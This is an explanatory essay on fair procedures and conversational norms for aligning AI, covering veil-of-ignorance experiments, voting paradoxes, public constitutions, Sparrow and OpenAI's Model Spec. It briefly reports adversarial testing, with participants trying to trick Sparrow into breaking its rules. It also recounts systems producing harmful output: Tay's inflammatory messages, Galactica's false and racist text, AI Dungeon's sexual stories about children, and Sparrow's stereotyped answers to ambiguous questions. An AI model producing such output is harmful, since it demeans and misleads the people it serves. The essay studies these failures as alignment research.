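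The studies offered only two principles, and their effects were easy to predict. The results therefore do not show which principle people would choose from a longer list, or what they would choose if they could not predict the effects. In earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, many people favoured a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixtures for AI. Gabriel and McKee acknowledge that real AI systems often follow many rules, with complex side effects.

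The fields were also a matter of luck. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, reviewed research on how people think income should be shared and found that they care a great deal about why some have more than others. People might be less willing to direct the AI's help to a player whose harvest was poor because they hardly tried. Schokkaert and Tarroux also found that people choose differently behind a veil of ignorance than as an impartial planner for others, and that a majority will not necessarily support policies that favour the worst-off.

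More importantly for Gabriel's argument, the experiment hid only the participant's field. His version of the veil also hides people's moral beliefs, because moral disagreement is the problem he wants to solve, and an experimenter can't make participants forget those beliefs. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes a similar point about wealth: a rich person behind the veil still has a lifetime of experience of being rich. It proposes asking a language model instead, because a model has no fixed material position of its own. But a model learns from what people have written, so it may still have their prejudices. The experiment is therefore evidence that hiding people's interests makes them choose more impartially, but it provides little evidence about whether people with different moral outlooks would agree.

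In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the experiment a proof of concept with a relatively small number of people in the United Kingdom, and said that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate methods.

### Adding up views, and voting on them

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual judgments into one collective decision. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that this can go wrong even with three voters. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must choose one of three principles for an AI system: follow its user's wishes, help the worst-off first, or produce the most benefit overall.

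| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | User's wishes | Worst-off | Most benefit |
| Ben | Worst-off | Most benefit | User's wishes |
| Carla | Most benefit | User's wishes | Worst-off |

Ana and Carla prefer the user's wishes to the worst-off, Ana and Ben prefer the worst-off to most benefit, and Ben and Carla prefer most benefit to the user's wishes. Each principle therefore loses to another by 2 votes to 1. If the group votes in two rounds, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. For example, if the first vote is between the user's wishes and the worst-off, the user's wishes win that round and then lose to most benefit.

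In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He showed that no rule can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person can always get their way.

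His theorem applies to rankings, so asking for scores might avoid it. Suppose Ana scores the three principles 10, 7 and 0 in her order of preference, Ben scores them 10, 6 and 0 in his, and Carla scores them 10, 9 and 0 in hers. The user's wishes then win with 19 points, against 17 for the worst-off and 16 for most benefit. But if Carla had given her second choice 6 instead of 9, the worst-off would have won, although nobody's order of preference had changed. The result depends on whether Carla's 9 means the same as anyone else's and whether she is telling the truth.

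Gabriel has further objections to an AI that continuously collects and adds up what people want. People's preferences are often inconsistent and change with the way a choice is described. Adding them up ignores who gets what. Someone must also first decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and social choice theory cannot settle those questions.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reduces the second of these problems by giving ways to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. It tests them on people's preferences about kidney allocation and food donations, among other things. It also finds that the usual method of training language models on human feedback largely ignores how to combine different people's preferences. Limits on harm would address much of Gabriel's complaint about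 distribution, but somebody would still have to set them.

He prefers voting and public deliberation. Voting treats people as equals, lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed, and may produce better decisions. Above all, it can make a decision legitimate, which he thinks matters most for systems that act on a national or international scale. He draws on Mahendra Prasad's proposal that an AI's basic rules need this kind of endorsement, while lower-level rules could be delegated.

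The advantage of voting must come mainly from deliberation, because the majority cycle is itself a problem with voting, and Gabriel admits that such paradoxes could return when people decide how to vote. Ana, Ben and Carla could talk and find a compromise that was not on the list, such as following the user's wishes unless someone badly off would suffer. They could also agree on a voting rule beforehand and change it if it worked badly. They might do neither, but they would have no chance to try if an AI added up their preferences in real time.

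### Six tests, and rules drawn from the public

At the end of the paper, Gabriel lists what a good procedure would achieve. It should be fair, giving no party an arbitrary advantage. It should produce concrete guidance, stay stable over time, be comprehensive enough to leave few gaps, and include everyone willing to cooperate. It should also be able to deal with widespread moral error. Several groups have since tried to draw rules for language models from the public, so these tests can be applied to real procedures.

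In *Beyond Preferences* (not the 2024 paper with a similar title), Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) produced a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a model. An earlier method inferred such principles from which of two answers people preferred, but a choice can have many explanations, which is again the problem of revealed preferences. In one example, a user writes in nonsense words and gets two polite requests for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one, saying that the shorter one seemed dismissive. Bell and colleagues therefore used people's written reasons, together with survey answers about how AI should behave in general. A language model turned these into candidate principles, and software grouped similar ones, had them summarised, and kept the ten that scored best.

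They then showed 51 people this list and one made by the earlier method, and 40 preferred the new list for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people judged individual principles without seeing the lists, the two sets scored about the same on most criteria, and the earlier method's principles did slightly better on fairness. People seem to have valued the new list's overall balance, since it included ethics and accuracy while the earlier list was mostly about style.

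OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started with rules the company had already written. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, and the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Because the model had also been trained on data about human preferences, some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Model Spec.

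Both projects do poorly on fairness and inclusion. OpenAI required participants to read English, made the final decisions itself, and did not go back to ask participants about its proposals. Bell and colleagues took more care to represent different groups when they sorted the survey answers, but the people who gave those answers never saw the resulting principles. The software treated closely clustered answers as a stand-in for consensus. Bell and colleagues say their list is only a candidate, which the people it affects should discuss and ratify.

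The ten principles are not very concrete either. One tells the AI to act without bias and uphold "ethical standards", the kind of phrase Mittelstadt complained about. Vague principles can still change behaviour, though. The researchers trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They judged that 11% of the answers from the model trained on the new list contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model. But ten principles leave many gaps, and nobody has checked whether people would still endorse them after living with the results.

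A public vote would meet some of these objections. In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses the resulting constitution to test other models, and reports that it has 75 clauses and that about 1,000 American adults took part. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a form of majority rule, since the principles govern the model even when the person using it voted against them.

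*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the views of people who lose the vote on record. National AI models, with Denmark as the example, would have constitutions that citizens regularly revise. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested, or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, with a record of who supported it and why. To count as contested, a disagreement would have to persist after informed discussion, be shared by a group rather than held only by individuals, and concern values rather than facts.

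This handles moral error better than the other projects do. If the majority is wrong, the correction may already be written down, and a group that always loses can point to the record. Beltoft and colleagues also simulated the process and found that it held up when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee that decides on changes acted in good faith. The result depends heavily on that condition, and a simulation cannot show how a country would find such a committee.

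Beltoft and colleagues' proposal also makes the rules less concrete, because those who train and deploy the model must decide how it handles a contested provision. The model might present both views, follow the majority by default, or refer the question to a person. If Danes disagreed about whether an assistant should help someone gamble, the constitution would contain both positions, and a developer would still have to decide whether the assistant helps.

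## September 2022: norms of conversation for science, politics and storytelling

The September post is based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They accept that reducing harm is useful, but object that it fixes particular problems without settling what good speech is. An agent with those problems fixed may still not be good to talk to. Complaints about harm also raise that broader question. Someone who objects that language models output falsehoods needs some idea of what truthfulness requires, and whether it requires the same of a novelist as of a chemist.

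Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose using a principle-based approach alongside harm reduction, starting from the norms that make communication succeed. Gabriel had also argued for fair principles in 2020, but the 2022 principles are narrower and describe only good conversation.

### What an agent does when it speaks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at language through syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Syntax concerns grammatical form, and semantics concerns literal meaning. The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but has no clear meaning. Pragmatics concerns how context and purpose shape what an utterance means. In one example from the paper, a person upset about politics in the Middle East asks an agent what to do, and the agent suggests doing whatever makes them feel better. Taken literally, this advice would include bullying a colleague. People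 don't take it that way because they share unstated assumptions with the speaker, which philosophers call common ground.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then use a standard division of utterances into five kinds, which comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. Each kind has its own test of validity.

| Kind | Example | Test | Advice for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive: describes the world | "It's raining", about London | Is it raining in London now? | Suitable, if true |
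| Directive: tries to get the listener to act | "Seek out therapy immediately" | Does the listener have reason to pursue the goal, and would the action achieve it? | Match the listener's wants or needs |
| Expressive: conveys a state of mind | "I'm so angry right now" | Does the speaker have that state of mind? | Be wary, since an agent may have no such states |
| Performative: changes something by being said | A head of state declares war | Does the world change as the words declare? | Avoid in most contexts, for lack of authority |
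| Commissive: commits the speaker to future action | A promise to help if your bicycle breaks down | Does the speaker keep the commitment? | Avoid without the memory or means to keep it |

They conclude that no single measure of truth would work for everything an agent says. Advice can be based on accurate facts and still be bad for the person who receives it.

As an exception to the advice about expressives, a therapy agent may say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the patient understands what kind of system is talking. But helping the patient does not give the agent a feeling, so the exception sets aside the test in the table. It makes more sense to treat the phrase as a courtesy, like "Dear" at the start of a letter. Many expressives, such as thanks and routine apologies, would then not require the speaker to have a mind, and designers should worry mainly about the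 ones that claim a real feeling.

### Four maxims that need a purpose

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, held that people in conversation cooperate, and that each contribution should suit the purpose they have accepted. He spelled this out in four maxims. The maxim of **quantity** is to give as much information as the purpose needs and not much more. The maxim of **quality** is not to say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. The maxim of **relation** is to be relevant, and the maxim of **manner** is to be clear and brief and to avoid ambiguity.

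Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think a good agent should observe all four maxims, but that the maxims are incomplete on their own. What counts as quality, for example, depends on the purpose of the conversation. Scientists brainstorming hypotheses can reasonably offer a hunch, while a journal article needs tested evidence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore add discursive ideals, which are norms that make conversation go well in a particular domain, and work through three domains.

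**Science** aims to explain, predict and control the world. Its ideals include evidence, consistency, predictive accuracy and simplicity, and these can conflict. For example, a straight line through data is easy to understand, but a complicated curve may fit better. An agent should say how certain it is, keep opinion apart from fact, and be able to explain the value judgments within science. For example, researchers who require a lot of evidence before calling a chemical toxic will rarely label a safe one wrongly, which benefits its producers, but they will more often approve a dangerous one as safe.

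The paper's example is Galactica, a model that Meta trained on 48 million scientific articles, textbooks and other sources. Meta withdrew the public demo in November 2022, after three days, because the model produced false, racist or sexist text in response to some prompts. Training on scientific sources was evidently not enough for the model to learn the standards of science.

In **democratic debate**, people try to manage their differences and cooperate. The main ideal is civility, which the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun describes as communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. At a minimum, civility rules out insults, threats and deliberate attempts to wreck the discussion. It tends to require little more than this under theories that see democracy as adding up individual interests, and more under theories built on a common good. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie civility to equal respect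 rather than local manners, because a caste society may regard humiliating deference as polite.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because its messages were so obscene and inflammatory. Both harm reduction and the ideal of civility would condemn Tay. Civility helps explain why its messages mattered so much in a public forum, where insults deny people the equal standing that debate depends on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that an agent has no right to free speech of its own, and that nobody has to tolerate its supposed opinions.

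**Storytelling** aims at original work, self-expression and beauty. Literal truth matters much less, and an agent playing a character may express anger or make promises. Even the norm of civility may not apply easily to a private exchange between a writer and a machine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss AI Dungeon, an adventure game by the start-up Latitude, which sometimes responded to players' prompts with sexual stories about children. They reject the use of fiction as cover for malicious content. But the ideal of originality can't rule out such content, because it encourages breaking rules, so designers still need harm reduction, at least in this domain.

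### Proxima Centauri, in science and in a story

In the blog post, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the scientific ideal with an agent that reports that "Proxima Centauri is the closest star to earth" and gives its distance as 4.246 light years. They say the agent should do so only after the underlying model has checked that the statement corresponds with the facts. The statement is false, because Proxima Centauri is the closest star after the Sun, which is about eight light minutes away.

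The sentence is partly defensible on pragmatic grounds. If two astronomers are discussing where to send a probe beyond the solar system, they have already excluded the Sun, so the sentence is true as they understand it. But it would be a false answer to a pupil who asks which star is closest to Earth, and would break the maxim of quality. Even between the astronomers, adding "after the Sun" would better follow the maxim of manner, because those three words remove the ambiguity.

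The example also shows that checking is harder than the post suggests. A system that looked the sentence up might find the same loose wording on many web pages and accept it. To judge the sentence properly, the system would have to work out how this listener will understand it.

The same sentence could be appropriate in a story. If the plot begins after somebody has destroyed the Sun, Proxima Centauri is the closest star to Earth in that world. A novelist might also want a pompous schoolmaster to get this wrong. The maxim of quality still applies in a way, since the narrator should not accidentally contradict the invented world. But if the novelist asks which star is closest in reality, the agent should answer truthfully.

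### Advice to designers, and its limits

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude from their argument that designers will need different methods to check different kinds of utterance, and that the people who label training data should be diverse enough to notice what words imply. They also suggest that developers could use the norms to evaluate real conversations.

A more ambitious idea is "context construction and elucidation". Someone may join a conversation without knowing which values make it go well, and an agent could make those values apparent as it talks. If two neighbours were arguing online about a cycle lane, an agent moderating the discussion might restate each person's concern fairly and ask for the reason behind it, so that both see what a respectful argument looks like. This could help, but it gives the agent some power over how people argue. OpenAI tells its models to avoid steering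 users with an agenda, and a person who thinks anger is the right response to injustice might see lessons in civility as this kind of steering. The idea is easier to defend if the agent is open about what it is doing, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also want.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel admit that people dispute these ideals, and call for public discussion and participation to help settle what they are and how to weigh them against each other. In this respect, the 2022 proposal depends on the unfinished 2020 work on fair ways to choose principles.

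Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also acknowledge that they consider only written English, rely on one tradition in English-speaking philosophy and linguistics, and give an impressionistic account of each domain. Real conversations can cross domains, as political satire does when it deliberately breaks norms of civility to expose hypocrisy. An agent helping a satirist would have to follow the ideals of both storytelling and debate, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no rule for when those ideals conflict.

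### Sparrow, a rule-trained agent from the same month

On 22 September 2022, sixteen days after the post, DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) presented Sparrow, a research system that answered questions and could search the web for evidence. Gabriel was also one of the researchers behind it. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) explains how the team trained it. Some participants chose the best of several answers, while others tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule. The team used both kinds of judgment to score Sparrow's answers during reinforcement learning.

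Several of Sparrow's 23 rules match the philosophical advice. Sparrow must not claim to have feelings or to have taken actions in the real world, and must not say things that are obviously false. The last rule would hinder storytelling, but the team had restricted Sparrow to information-seeking conversation, where success and harm are easier to define. This was a sensible way to begin if norms do differ between domains.

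Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third of the rate for the original model. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, participants judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. An answer can meet that standard without being true, and the Proxima Centauri sentence could meet it too. The researchers also checked a small set of ordinary conversations themselves and rated 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, against 63% for a version without search or the new training.

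The Sparrow study gives some support for spelling norms out. Participants agreed with each other more when Glaese and colleagues asked them about specific harms (0.53) than about harm in general (0.37), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A norm like "be civil" would probably also need to be broken down into more specific rules.

The results also expose a gap in the 2022 proposal. An agent could avoid stereotypes in every individual answer and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. The five kinds and the maxims apply to one utterance at a time, so nobody could use them to detect this unequal respect. Training made some of these biases worse. On ambiguous questions where the right answer was "I don't know", the base model was right 87% of the time and the trained model 65%, and the new mistakes tended to follow stereotypes. These mistakes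 also violate the maxim of quality, since the model lacked adequate evidence for its answers.

### Can one assistant tell which domain it is in?

Sparrow had one domain, but people now use the same assistant for science, politics and fiction. The largest relevant study is Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 700,000 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers required interpretation as well as facts. A Claude model then labelled the values that seemed to guide each response, identifying 3,307 different values.

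Some values appeared across many kinds of tasks, most consistently transparency, followed by helpfulness and thoroughness. Others depended heavily on the task. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when people wanted relationship advice, and "human agency" when they discussed the ethics of technology. "Historical accuracy" was strongly associated with controversial historical events, and "creative collaboration" with science fiction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed a similar structure, with a few general norms and more specific ideals for each domain.

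The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. A label such as "historical accuracy" comes close to naming the task, so we would expect it to appear in conversations about history. The selection also removed most purely factual exchanges, which would best test the scientific ideal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a Claude model may be biased when it judges Claude. They recorded which values appeared but not whether those values suited the conversation, and an assistant that varies its norms by context can still choose the wrong ones.

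Knowing the domain would not be enough either. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) examines 593 responses, from 187 ethically sensitive conversations, by a careers chatbot that a European public employment service had built on ChatGPT. It identifies nine relevant values and 32 ways the chatbot fell short of them. The most common failures were lapses of attention, which affected about 26% of the responses. For example, the chatbot suggested teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach.

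Such mistakes break Grice's maxim of relation, which explains them without any special ideal for careers advice. Other mistakes were in tone. The chatbot told one user that it was sorry to hear about their mental health problems and their search for a new career, which the researchers marked as condescending. The therapy agent was permitted to say almost the same thing, "I'm sorry to hear that". Some of these norms therefore seem too specific to set for a whole domain, because they depend on what a particular person has just said. But Motnikar and colleagues relied on researchers' judgments, and the users might have minded less.

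Companies take a more practical approach in their published rules. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sets some limits that no context can change and makes many other rules defaults. A user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. The company considered letting its models derive such answers from general principles during a conversation, but decided this would be impractical and make their behaviour less predictable. Its example is political debate, where a model has to stay neutral while helping the user explore ideas. This is a fair objection to giving an agent only the ideals of a domain. Still, the defaults work only if the model recognises when the context has changed, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

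When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells the model to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. Suppose the novelist with the destroyed Sun asks, without explanation, "Which star is closest to Earth?" Under this rule, the model might well answer from within the story. That would be right if the novelist is checking the plot, but it could mislead someone who has moved on to homework. Leaving someone with a false belief is worse than briefly interrupting the fiction with a needless fact. When in doubt about a question like this, an assistant should give the true answer and mention the story's answer too.

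### Promises from agents that remember and act

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel advised against promises only for agents that lack a persistent identity or the means to do what they promise, and some agents now have more of both. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company released a coding model in November 2025 for long projects that involve more text than it can process at once. Two months earlier, OpenAI had added principles for agents to the Model Spec, comparing the assistant to a consultant who may act only within the scope of work agreed with the client and should keep irreversible actions to a minimum.

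An agreement of this kind contains many commissives. If a user asks an agent to test a program and change nothing else, and the agent agrees, the user needs to be able to treat that as a commitment. An agent that refused to make commitments would be harder to trust with the work. Sparrow's rule against claiming real-world actions is similarly dated. The rule kept Sparrow honest, but it would stop an agent that had just sent an email from saying so, as it should.

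The original test, whether the speaker keeps the commitment, still applies. Memory is the obvious weak point. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may cut older parts of a very long conversation, and that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. A promise from the first hour could be lost this way while the user still relies on it. Agents should therefore promise only what they have the tools and permission to do, keep a record of the promise outside the conversation, and say promptly if they cannot deliver. OpenAI already requires something close to that prompt notice when a model cannot carry out an instruction, and in August 2026 it added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

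Better memory does not make an agent answerable for a broken promise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel held that the agents of their time were not moral agents and could not bear responsibility for what they said. Someone who relies on an agent's promise to renew their insurance needs to know beforehand whether the company that supplied the agent will pay for an accident if the agent forgets.
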